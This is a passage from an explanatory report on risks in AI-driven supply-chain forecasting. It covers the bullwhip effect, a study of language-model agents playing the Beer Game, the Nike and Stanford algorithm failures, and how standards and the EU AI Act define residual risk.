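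Chen and colleagues also show that letting every stage see customer demand reduces the bullwhip effect but doesn't remove it. Each stage then uses the same forecast, and L in the formula becomes the total lead time up to that stage. With three lead times of two weeks, the variance at the third stage is 6.28 times that of customer demand, compared with at least 9.5 times without sharing.

Averaging over ten weeks instead of five also cuts the ratio per stage, from 2.12 to 1.48, but a real change in demand then takes ten weeks to reach the forecast in full. Exponential smoothing with the same typical forecast error as the five-week average gives a higher ratio, 2.87. A buyer who compared those two forecasts for accuracy would find no difference, even though exponential smoothing would make orders to suppliers vary much more.

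The calculation assumes that a retailer can return surplus stock at no cost, although simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest this makes little difference. The growth is smaller if high demand in one week tends to follow high demand the week before. Bulk ordering, price promotions and rationing can also add to it. When buyers expect a supplier to ration a product in proportion to orders, they order more than they need. A single shortage can therefore lower the use a hospital records and raise the orders a manufacturer records, and models trained on the two records will misjudge demand in opposite directions.

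The bullwhip effect can occur without a black box, since every rule in this derivation fits on one line. If the model is opaque, staff also can't tell by inspecting it how strongly it reacts to last week's demand, but they can measure the reaction by adding 100 packs to last week's sales and running the model again. If the order rises by 200 packs, the model reacts more strongly than the five-week average does, and suppliers should expect larger swings in orders.

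### When many buyers use one vendor's model

Suppose ten distributors each sell 1,000 packs a week. If each has its own model, and each model is typically wrong by 100 packs in either direction, many of the errors cancel, and the total order of about 10,000 packs is typically wrong by about 316, or 3%. If all ten use one vendor's model and it forecasts 10% too low, the errors add up, and the total is 1,000 packs short every week. The distributors also can't lend one another stock, because they all run low together.

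A shared error is also harder to recognise. A distributor that compares its orders with its competitors' will find that everyone is ordering 10% less, which looks like a fall in national demand. Correcting the error can then cause a surge in orders. If the vendor repairs the model for all ten distributors after eight weeks of short deliveries, and each adds 1,100 packs to its usual order to catch up, the manufacturer receives orders for 21,000 packs in one week, up from 9,000 the week before. It will probably have to ration, which encourages buyers to inflate their orders.

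Chen and colleagues show that when retailers share the same lead time and average over the same number of weeks, the lower bound on the growth of variance is the same for many retailers as for one. More retailers can make their combined demand steadier in percentage terms, but the manufacturer still sees the variance of that demand multiplied by 2.12.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same danger for AI products in general. It argues that the chains of firms behind these products lack the separate modules and spare capacity that would make a failure easy to isolate and correct, and that responsibility is spread over many firms. Its main example is a stylised health-care market, so the paper supports the reasoning but doesn't document a shortage of goods caused by a shared model. A distributor can reduce its exposure with a forecast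 that doesn't come from the vendor, such as the transparent one it already runs for critical medicines.

### AI agents in the Beer Game

The examples so far assume a model that gives the same order whenever it receives the same data, but language-model agents often give different orders. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such agents run every stage of a supply chain. They used the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how many cases of beer to order. Only the retailer sees customer demand, which in the standard version is 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and shipping takes two more. Each case in stock costs 0.50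 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs 1.00.

A different agent played each of the four roles and could not see the others' data. The researchers ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same demand and instructions. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation of the total cost divided by its average.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
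|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

For both GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, the worst run cost more than twice the model's average, although nothing outside the agents had changed. The paper's figures for variation are inconsistent. Its text gives a range of 26% to 45% for these three models, which leaves out the 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. Another passage gives 13% to 46%, apparently from a shorter 20-week version of the game that included more models.

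The 13% figure is for GPT-4o mini, an older model whose average cost in the 20-week game was 7,093, more than twice the student teams' 3,207. Its results varied little because they were nearly always bad, so low variation alone doesn't indicate quality. The student teams' costs also varied widely, from 1,583 to 14,755 across six 25-week games, and the researchers had excluded a seventh game that cost 79,879. Different students played each game, so these figures don't show how much one team's costs would vary if it replayed the same game.

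Long and colleagues call the pattern agent bullwhip, meaning that differences between repeated runs of the same agents facing the same demand increase up the chain or over time. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in a given week were nearly the same in every run, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely. Each agent's orders also differed more between runs as the weeks passed. A slightly larger order in one run leaves more stock the following week, which changes the next order and widens the difference between the runs.

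The researchers also held demand at 4 cases every week to rule it out as a cause. Orders still differed between runs, and the differences still increased over time and further up the chain. The usual remedies for the bullwhip effect, such as smoother forecasts, act mainly on swings that begin with customers, whereas these swings began with the agents.

In the paper's simplified mathematical model of this effect, each agent uses exponential smoothing and adds a random error to its stock target. A target that is 10 cases too high one week makes that week's order 10 cases too large and the next one 10 too small. An error with variance σ² therefore adds 2σ² to the variance of that agent's orders, and every later stage multiplies the result by at least the factor in Chen and colleagues' formula. If that factor is 2.87 and every agent's error has the same variance, the variance of orders is at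 least 2σ² at the first stage and 24σ² at the third, even if customers buy the same amount every week.

#### Voting, budgets and training

Long and colleagues tried to reduce the variation by asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer, but the orders still varied widely between runs. Using the median answer gave similar results. They conclude that the agents lack a sound ordering policy. For instance, an agent may ignore stock that is already on its way and order it again, and if nearly all its answers repeat this mistake, the most common answer will contain it. But an agent that made the same mistake every time would produce the same bad orders in every run, so this can't fully explain the variation. Some randomness must remain after the answers are combined, perhaps when two answers are almost equally common, and the supply chain then amplifies it.

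A spending limit worked better. The researchers capped the agents' total spending at twice total customer demand. For Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game, the average cost fell by 22%, the coefficient of variation fell from 26% to 12%, and the highest cost fell by 45%. In the 20-week game, a budget cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and only 3% for the Qwen model. (An appendix labels that model Qwen2.5 3B, so it is unclear which version produced the 3%.)

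The cap suits the Beer Game because the most expensive mistake in the game is a panic order that is far too large. It doesn't prevent orders that are too small, which the hospital distributor fears most, and a cap set too low could cause them. The researchers also knew total demand in advance, which no distributor does. In the game, a missing case costs only twice as much as a surplus one, so an agent with a low total cost could still run out more often than a hospital could accept.

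Further training helped most. Qwen-3 4B played groups of simulated games with random demand, and the training procedure made decisions more likely if they led to lower costs than comparable decisions in the same group. This training cut its average cost in the standard game from 1,585 to 952 and its highest cost from 2,847 to 1,353. Its coefficient of variation was 13% after training, and no agent ordered 100 or more cases in any week. Adding a budget to the trained model improved results only slightly.

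The researchers then trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs. These agents did worse than the untrained ones. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of system-wide cost information. But in their successful version, too, the reward for each decision was based on the later costs of the agent that made it. The clearer difference is that that version trained one model on the experience of all four roles. Either way, a distributor that trains an agent only on its own records shouldn't expect the same improvement.

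Data sharing had mixed effects. Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its swings helped GPT-4o mini much more, but made the more capable models do worse than with current demand alone. Information about stock levels, which usually helps people, often increased the swings. A buyer therefore has to test each new data feed on the agents it will use.

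These results come from a simulation with one product, one supplier per stage and small models that newer ones have since surpassed. The simulation measures how unstable the agents' orders are. It doesn't test whether anyone can explain those orders, which depends on whether the agents' stated reasons reflect how they actually chose them. Thirty runs are also too few to show much about failures that happen once in a thousand runs. A buyer can still use the method by running a vendor's agent 30 times on data from the same past month and checking the spread of its orders before the average.

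### Nike's planning software

Real failures are harder to trace than simulated ones, because several things go wrong together and the companies involved have reasons to blame each other. In June 2000 Nike began using demand- and supply-planning software from i2. On 26 February 2001 it cut its profit forecast for the quarter from at least 50 cents a share to 34 to 38 cents, and said the new system had led to shortages of some shoes, surpluses of others and late deliveries. The problems cost Nike $80 million to $100 million in shoe sales that quarter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I2 Shares Plunge After Complaint on Product* (2001). Nike had also made 5 million pairs of spring shoes that nobody had ordered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*.

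In Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit*, Nike's spokesmen attribute some of the surplus to orders that the company placed in both the old system and the new one. They also say that the new system lost other orders. Executives at i2 blamed the way Nike had customised the software. According to court documents from shareholders who sued Nike, summarised in CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, the demand-forecasting and production-planning programs followed different rules and stored data in different formats. The forecasting program also deleted order data six to eight weeks after entry, so planners couldn't look up what they had asked each factory to make.

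These claims come from people who were suing the company. The judge dismissed their complaint in *In Re Nike, Inc. Securities Litigation* (King, 2002) but allowed them to file a new one. The ruling depended on whether they had shown what Nike's executives knew, so it didn't settle what had gone wrong in the software. Nike's managers did admit to CIO that the system was slow, had bugs and didn't connect well with other systems, and that planners had too little training before it went live.

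Faulty data transfer and a missing check explain most of what Nike and the shareholders describe. If someone had compared the orders in the two systems with those the factories received, the duplicates would have shown up early. Neither account shows that the forecasts were wrong for reasons nobody could follow. CIO argues that Nike's real mistake was to rely on demand-forecasting software at all, but it doesn't compare any forecast with later sales. Nike later moved its short- and medium-range shoe planning to a system based more on actual orders, and had people check whether its demand models' results made sense.

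The case also shows the effect of a long lead time. Nike said it had fixed the problems by November 2000, but the losses came in the quarter that ended in February. Its manufacturing cycle took nine months, and repairing the software did not change the orders it had already placed for shoes.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine used a formula to decide which employees would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven went to residents, the doctors in training who treat many of its patients (Route Fifty, *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*, 2020). The residents protested that senior staff who had worked from home since March were ahead of them. Stanford's leaders apologised (Michigan Public, 2020), and the hospital dropped the formula.

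Stanford's leaders blamed an error in the algorithm, but it was not a black box. STAT News' *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020) describes a rules-based formula, and Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, told Marketplace that it was not that complex. It gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, according to a slide described in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm*. The inputs included age, job type and how common COVID-19 was in the employee's job and department. According to BigDATAwire (2020), employees got points for being under 25 or over 65. Most residents are between those ages, so they would have gained no points from that rule.

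The formula's designers could follow every step, but the residents couldn't because Stanford hadn't published the formula. BigDATAwire found it unclear how two nearly identical inputs were supposed to differ. In Government Technology, Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who has studied racial bias in health-care algorithms, says that Stanford had asked its algorithm the wrong question. If the aim was to protect staff exposed to the virus at work, points for age could make the score serve that aim less well. The press accounts don't establish whether the data on residents were also wrong.

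A missing or ignored check is the best-supported cause. If someone had counted the doses by type of job before releasing the list, seven in 5,000 would have stood out. The residents wrote that staff identified the error on the Tuesday and that leaders decided not to revise the list before its release that Thursday. If they are right, staff caught the error but nobody acted on it. Explaining the formula wouldn't have helped, since any single employee's score could be calculated correctly and look reasonable on its own.

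### Retail forecasts in early 2020

When the first COVID-19 lockdowns began in March 2020, shoppers stocked up on toilet paper, flour and hand sanitiser, and many shops ran out. This was drift, a change in demand, supply or data that makes past performance a poor guide to the future. A model trained on earlier years had no comparable month in its data, however good that data was.

A transparent model would also have failed. Suppose a shop uses exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2 on the latest week, and weekly demand doubles from 1,000 packs to 2,000. The forecast is 1,200 after one week and only 1,488 after three. If shoppers then have full cupboards and buy 700 packs, the forecast is more than double actual sales. A model that reacts faster would do better in the first weeks, but it would also pass a larger swing in orders to suppliers. Staff who could read the smoothing formula would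 have known why the forecast was slow to adjust and could have overridden it sooner.

A shop with a perfect forecast can still run out of toilet paper if the factory has none left to send, so empty shelves don't prove that a retailer's forecasts were to blame. An investigator would need the forecast as it stood on the day, the order staff placed and the quantity the supplier delivered to tell the two causes apart, and a retailer that kept only sales records would have none of these.

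## Defining the residual risk

A simple check could have caught much of what went wrong at Nike and Stanford. Whoever approves the distributor's model therefore has to judge the residual risk, which is what can still go wrong with such checks in place. Standards and laws define residual risk differently, so the same system can look safe under one definition and dangerous under another.

### What each definition counts

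ISO 31000, the international risk-management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Its accompanying vocabulary defines residual risk as the risk that remains after treatment. Treatment can mean removing a hazard or passing the cost to someone else through a contract or an insurance policy. Suppose the distributor expects ten serious under-orders a year and owes the hospital €20,000 for each. If it buys insurance that pays 90% of these penalties, its expected annual loss falls from €200,000 to €20,000, excluding the premium, but the hospital still runs out of medicine ten times a year. These shortages would count towards the distributor's residual risk if it made patients' access to medicine one of its objectives, but the standard leaves that choice to the organisation.

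In the ISO vocabulary, residual risk can also include unidentified risks. This matters for an opaque model because a list of known hazards, each with a control, can look complete while the model still has an undetected fault.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and residual risk is what remains after risk-reduction measures. Under this definition, insurance doesn't reduce risk, because it doesn't prevent harm. Lost sales, such as Nike's, would not count as harm. The definition doesn't specify how to combine probability with severity, what period to consider, or whose risk to assess.

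The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, describes residual risk in two ways. One passage uses the ISO wording. Another defines it as the sum of all unmitigated risks and recommends that organisations document it for downstream buyers and end users. Taken literally, the second definition would exclude any risk that a control reduces but doesn't remove. For example, if a pharmacist's review catches four in five dangerous orders, one in five still reaches the hospital, and the vendor should report that remaining risk.

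Adding up risks also requires a common unit. The distributor can add the expected numbers of serious under-orders from different hazards, as long as it counts each order only once. But a total of 52 a year could mean one a week or 52 in the same week, and the second is far worse if hospitals rely on borrowing stock from one another. The people who would go without medicine neither buy nor use the software. NIST recognises that residual risk affects them, as *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) points out, but documents written for buyers and users may never reach them.

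Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of a high-risk AI system to be acceptable. Both tests are necessary. A vendor might accept one serious under-order a year from each of 20 hazards but reject a total of 20. Or it might accept the total but reject the risk from a single hazard that causes most of the under-orders and affects one children's hospital. Article 9(5) doesn't define residual risk, and the Act doesn't say how much of it is acceptable. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. An error that arises because a hospital reports its stock late might therefore fall outside it, even though the harm to the patient is the same.

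### The draft European standard

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting a standard to help providers manage risk as the Act requires. The draft, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It excludes risks to organisations themselves, so a penalty that the distributor pays would not count. Damage to property counts only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. For example, a broken freezer would count if it caused patients to miss their vaccinations.

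The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify a level. One vendor could set its limit at five serious under-orders a year and another at 50, and the scope of the standard would not rule out either figure. The distributor would therefore learn little from a certificate of conformity until it had read the vendor's criteria. The contents list includes separate processes for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, in line with Article 9(5).

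iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page that reprints part of the draft, includes its definitions. They separate a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to the hazard, and from the harm itself. Suppose 100 orders in a year are too small. In 60 cases the hospital borrows stock in time, in 40 it runs out, and in ten of those 40 a patient misses a dose. A vendor could truthfully report 100, 40 or 10 as its number of failures, depending on the stage it counts. Serious under-orders are the 40. They are easier to count than missed doses, but they leave out how badly each shortage affected patients.

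The draft, prEN 18228, was not yet a European standard in early December 2026. The Finnish comment period closed on 9 July (SFS, 2026), and the German one ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip the final vote if the comment stage ends with approval. In that case, the committee would deal with the comments in the next version, so the first published version could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

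Even after publication, the standard would not have its full legal effect until it was cited in the EU's Official Journal. Under the Act, a provider is presumed to meet a requirement if it follows a standard cited there for that requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first such standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management. Following EN 18286 doesn't create a presumption that a provider has met Article 9.

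### Which supply-chain systems the AI Act covers

Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, and most supply-chain software probably isn't high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III of the Act, or because it is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I or a safety component of one. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists workforce management, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the Annex III areas, and medical devices, toys and lifts among the Annex I products.

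Software that assigns tasks to warehouse workers according to their past behaviour, or rates drivers' performance, is high-risk under the Act's entry on employment. No entry covers a model that decides how much medicine to send to a hospital. The entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not the supply of food or medicine. The entry on essential services covers decisions about individuals, such as whether someone is eligible for public health care. The rules on credit scoring protect natural persons, so they normally do not apply to scoring a company's reliability as a supplier. Customs software that scores containers assesses goods rather than people, although a system that profiled individual importers could be treated differently.

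The meaning of "safety component" has been harder to settle. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes the European Commission's draft of May 2026, which counted systems as safety components if their failure would endanger people, even if their stated purpose was efficiency. One example was software that improves combustion in a household gas appliance, since a fault could cause carbon monoxide poisoning. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's definition. According to its introductory text, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it is intended solely for purposes such as service efficiency or automation.

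A model sold to a water company to make ordering spare parts more efficient would have no safety function under the July text, even though water supply is on the Annex III list and a missing pump could endanger health. The legal category is therefore a poor guide to danger. A provider of software that assigns warehouse shifts may have to assess residual risk under Article 9, while the vendor of the distributor's medicine model doesn't have to, even though that model's errors can leave patients untreated.

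According to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to the products and safety components in Annex I from 2 August 2028. Legal 500 notes that these dates don't depend on whether the standards are ready. If prEN 18228 appears on schedule, providers of Annex III systems will have about eight months to apply it. High-risk systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

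Article 9 also binds the provider, normally the vendor, rather than the company that uses the software. The distributor can still write the same duty into its contract. It could require the vendor to follow prEN 18228, disclose its criteria for acceptable risk, and report the residual risk for each hazard and in total. The distributor would then have to assess the risks from its own data, staff and hospitals.

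### Inherent risk and control effectiveness

Many risk registers calculate residual risk with a formula:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − control effectiveness)

The formula works if its terms are clearly defined. Suppose forecasting errors would cause 260 serious under-orders a year without controls, or one in every thousand of the distributor's order lines. If a pharmacist's review prevents 75% of them, 65 remain. Here, inherent risk is a count of events and effectiveness is the share of those events that the review prevents.

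Inherent risk is hard to observe, because few companies would run such a system without controls to count the failures. The distributor could estimate it by simulating the model's orders on past data with every check switched off. If it instead asks managers how bad things would be without controls, its calculation of residual risk will multiply a measured value by a guess.

A control's effectiveness also depends on which errors the model makes. Suppose 200 of the 260 errors are obvious, such as an order for zero vials, and 60 look plausible. The pharmacist catches 190 of the obvious ones but only six of the plausible ones, or about 75% overall. The vendor then releases an update that removes 180 of the obvious errors. The inherent risk drops to 80, and with the old effectiveness of 75%, the formula gives a residual risk of 20. But the pharmacist would miss one obvious error and 54 plausible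 ones, 55 in all. The review's overall effectiveness has fallen to 31%, even though the pharmacist is as good as before at finding each kind of error. With an opaque model, the distributor may not know that an update has changed the mix of errors until it tests the review again.

Extra controls can make the calculated residual risk look lower than it is. Two checks that each stop 80% of errors would leave about ten of the 260 errors if they failed independently, but 52 if they both missed the same ones. A control can also cause harm. Guaranteeing clinic A 60 of the 100 vials in the earlier example raised the total expected shortage from 40.8 vials to 41.7. The formula can show this only if the control is given a negative effectiveness, which most risk registers don't allow.

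Some controls reduce the severity of harm instead of its frequency. An emergency delivery may cut a shortage from two weeks to two days without preventing it. A single percentage for effectiveness doesn't show this difference, so the distributor should record how many shortages occur and how long they last.

### What a risk score measures

Scoring schemes put a number on risk even when nobody has counted any failures. *CORTEX* (2025) is an elaborate example for AI systems. It sorts more than 1,200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, into 29 groups of vulnerability. It multiplies likelihood by impact, adjusts the result for regulation, technical exposure and the setting where the system runs, and simulates how the score could vary.

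The incident reports are useful for finding hazards that a buyer might overlook. They can't establish how often a hazard occurs, because the database doesn't count systems that ran without a reported failure. The simulation doesn't solve this problem either. If an assessor enters a likelihood between 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, the simulation shows how the final score varies over that range. It can't show whether the range is right, or convert the score into a number of shortages.

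Such a score may rise because of poor documentation, which doesn't change tomorrow's order, or because of a strict legal duty, which might make the vendor more careful. The score can help a company with 200 AI systems decide which to examine first, but an approver can't tell from a score of 12 how many patients may go without medicine.

Even in the simplest schemes, multiplying ranks is also a problem because ranks give only the order of the categories. Rank 4 is above rank 2 but not necessarily twice as high. Suppose each step on both five-point scales stands for a tenfold increase. Likelihood runs from once in 100 years (rank 1) to 100 times a year (rank 5), and severity runs from one patient-day without medicine (rank 1) to 10,000 patient-days (rank 5).

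| Hazard | Likelihood rank | Severity rank | Score | Expected patient-days lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails in a national shortage | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| A new product code resets the forecast | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| A spending cap cuts a large order | 3 | 3 | 9 | 100 |

The product code has a higher score than the national shortage but a tenth of its expected harm. The spending cap has the same expected harm as the national shortage but almost twice the score. If each rank stands for ten times as much as the one below it, adding the ranks would put the hazards in the right order, but a company can't know this unless it has defined the ranks.

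The error grows when a company applies the residual-risk formula to a score. For example, a hazard with likelihood 5 and severity 4 scores 20 and causes 100,000 lost patient-days a year. A control that prevents 80% of the events leaves 20,000 lost patient-days a year, and the formula cuts the score to 4. An uncontrolled hazard with likelihood 1 and severity 4 also scores 4, although it causes only ten lost patient-days a year, 1/2,000 as many.

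If the distributor knows the frequencies behind the ranks, it should use the frequencies. Otherwise, it can still sort hazards into broad groups, as long as it doesn't do arithmetic on the labels.

### What opacity adds to the risk

An unexplained forecast does not injure a patient who gets the right medicine on time. In most supply decisions, opacity therefore makes other hazards worse rather than causing harm itself. The exceptions are decisions for which a person has a right to reasons. If an opaque system cuts a driver's shifts, the driver may be wronged even if the decision is correct. The definitions in prEN 18228 allow for this because they count interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if it causes no other loss.

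Opacity mainly affects how long an error lasts. In the earlier example of a model that ordered 100 packs too few each week, finding the fault after eight weeks of short deliveries instead of two raised the deficit from 500 packs to 1,100. If a transparent model has two such faults a year and staff find each after two weeks, the deficits total 1,000 packs. An opaque model with one such fault a year causes a larger deficit, 1,100 packs, if staff take eight weeks to find it.

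Errors may also take longer to correct when staff can't read the rule that caused them. Staff can often change a readable rule and check the other products that use it. Otherwise, they may have to override orders one at a time while they wait for the vendor, and they can't easily tell whether the repair has removed the cause or only the symptom. The distributor should include the correction time when it estimates the length of each shortage. If it then adds points for "lack of explainability", it counts the same effect twice.

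Opacity also makes the estimate of residual risk less certain, though not always by much. Suppose a transparent model and an opaque one each caused ten serious under-orders last year. If the products, hospitals and demand stay the same next year, the two records are equally good evidence of future risk. If conditions change, the transparent model's risk is easier to estimate, because staff may have traced all ten failures to uncorrected stockout records and can read the model's rules to judge how it would respond to a new hospital. For the opaque model, they know only that it failed ten times under last year's conditions.

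An approver should therefore set a higher upper bound on the risk for conditions that the records and tests don't cover, or exclude those conditions from the approval. The approver should not raise the best estimate just because a model is opaque, since the model may fail less often than the alternative. Good controls can narrow the gap between the best estimate and the upper bound. If software compares every order with recent use and holds those that are small by comparison, staff can catch some faults quickly without understanding the model.

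### A definition the distributor can use

The formal definitions omit details that an approver needs. For practical use, the residual risk from a hazard is how often it leads to a particular harm, and how severe that harm is, with controls working as they do in practice. The record should specify the harm, the people affected, the period, the controls and the conditions under which they operate. It should also give an estimate of the risk, an upper bound, the assumptions behind both, and the person responsible. The table applies this definition to the running example.

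| Item | Entry for the distributor's model |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An order line for a critical medicine is too small to last until the next delivery, whether because of a low forecast, a wrong stock figure or a later cap |
| Harm | The hospital runs out, and patients' treatment is late, changed or missed; staff record the days without stock and the patients affected |
| Who bears it | Patients at the hospitals supplied, especially those who need a medicine with no substitute |
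| Period | One year, or 260,000 order lines at 5,000 a week |
| Operating conditions | Current model version, products and hospitals; weekly orders; a three-week lead time; no national shortage or epidemic |
| Controls counted | The minimum order quantity, and a pharmacist's review of unusual lines at normal staffing, holidays included |
| Estimate | (blank) serious under-orders a year |
| Upper bound | (blank) serious under-orders a year, at (blank)% confidence |
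| Assumptions | Stock figures are correct when the model runs; hospitals report every shortage; the vendor announces each model change |
| Owner | The distributor's chief pharmacist, who can suspend automatic ordering |

A statement of residual risk should give the period and the number of orders as well as the failure rate, because a small percentage of many orders can be a large number of failures. At 5,000 order lines a week, a failure rate of 0.1% per line means five serious under-orders a week, or 260 a year. The distributor should also break the total down by medicine and hospital, because the average can be low even if one hospital runs out repeatedly.

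The entry counts shortages whatever their cause, because a patient is no better off when the forecast was right. But the safety stock in the running example is set to allow a 1% chance of running out, so some hospitals would run short even if the model had no fault. The distributor should report these shortages separately, since it could reduce them by holding more safety stock but not by explaining the model better.

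National shortages and epidemics need their own record. If the distributor leaves them out, the approval covers only normal conditions, and staff need a rule for what to do when those conditions end, such as returning to manual orders. The list of controls excludes emergency deliveries until the distributor has shown that they arrive in time.

The risk's owner must be able to act on it. A data analyst who can report a rise in shortages but can't stop the model is therefore unsuitable. The vendor's account manager is also unsuitable, because they have an interest in keeping the model running. The two blank rows need evidence from tests and records, but the statistical methods for filling them in are not part of the definition.

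### What could make the risk acceptable

None of the definitions includes a threshold for acceptable risk. British safety law commonly requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Suppose a second pharmacist would cost the distributor €60,000 a year and prevent an expected six serious under-orders a year, or €10,000 for each one. That cost might be hard to justify for a medicine with a close substitute but easy for an antidote without one.

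EU institutions have disagreed about whether cost should count in deciding how far to reduce risk. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examined the Commission's 2021 draft, which required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible". The draft took this phrase from EU rules on medical devices but omitted a qualification that protects the balance of benefit and risk. For medical devices, the Commission had earlier rejected a reading of the phrase that treated it like ALARP and allowed economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where companies could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to put their cost calculations in a separate document.

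Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a standard of reasonableness would work better because companies would have to state and defend their trade-offs. The final Act requires providers to reduce risk through design "as far as technically feasible", which still doesn't settle the role of cost. Their argument is especially persuasive for medicines, because every euro or vial the distributor uses to address one hazard is unavailable for another. A rule that ignores cost could therefore leave patients worse off overall.

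ALARP requires the company to consider what further measures are available, but a company that doesn't know why an opaque model fails may overlook the cheapest one. The distributor might conclude that it would need a second pharmacist for €60,000 when the vendor could have prevented the same errors by correcting one data field. A buyer who relies on ALARP should therefore ask the vendor to investigate a sample of failures before accepting that nothing more is practicable.

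Another reason to accept a risk is that the new system is safer than the present one. This is often the fairest comparison, because rejecting a model for being less than near-perfect also exposes patients to risk if pharmacists go on using a worse spreadsheet. But a poor present system sets a low standard. In Sierra Leone, where about 42% of requests had gone unfulfilled, a replacement that left 40% unfulfilled would meet it.

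The comparison can also hide a change in who bears the risk. Suppose the present method causes 40 serious under-orders a year, one at each of 40 hospitals, and the model would cause 30, all at three small hospitals. The total falls by a quarter, but each of the three hospitals goes from at most one serious under-order a year to about ten. Patients there could reasonably object to the change even though patients as a whole would benefit.

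van Lier and colleagues propose three conditions that address this kind of objection. They wrote about robots that go on learning after release, and argue that remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. To judge whether the risk is limited, a company must consider how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small risks add up, as well as likelihood and severity. A low probability doesn't by itself make a catastrophic harm acceptable. On this view, the three small hospitals would need separate attention however good the total looked.

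Whether a residual risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and whether the people harmed can get protection or redress. Hospitals may agree to a distributor's new system because they have no other supplier. Their agreement means that they have accepted the risk in practice, but not that it is fair to impose it on their patients. The distributor could consult hospital pharmacists and patient groups before it sets a risk limit, and guarantee emergency stock to the hospitals most at risk.

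The last condition is that the company can revise its assessment when circumstances change. The distributor should reopen the approval when there is a new model version, a lead time grows longer or a medicine loses its only substitute. Reassessment has little value if the distributor can't act on the result. If it has dismissed the staff who used to calculate orders and cancelled the old software, it may have to keep using the model even after finding that the risk has become unacceptable.

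The proposal gives no numerical limit either, and a company could describe almost any decision as justified. It works better alongside the other grounds than in place of them. The distributor could require the model to cause fewer serious under-orders than the present method, set a maximum for any one hospital, and adopt further controls until their cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove. It should write these limits down before it sees the model's test results, or it will be tempted to choose limits that the model already meets.

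## Estimating the risk from tests and records

The distributor's definition of residual risk left two rows blank, the estimate and the upper bound. Staff can begin to fill them in by counting failures, which does not require knowing how the model works. For each past order line, they should take the quantity the model proposed, before any control such as a minimum order or a pharmacist's review changed it, and work out whether the hospital would have run out with that quantity. They should measure separately how many of these errors the controls catch.

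### What a clean record shows

Suppose staff check 3,000 past order lines and find no serious under-order. If each line fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n lines are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

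p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 lines, the bound is 0.1%, which is 5 of the distributor's 5,000 weekly lines, or 260 lines a year. The true rate may be far lower or it may be higher, but if it is higher, fewer than one in 20 such samples would have been free of errors.

If staff do find failures, they replace the 3 with 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. Three failures in 3,000 lines give an estimated failure rate of 0.1% and an upper bound of 0.26%, or 13 failures a week.

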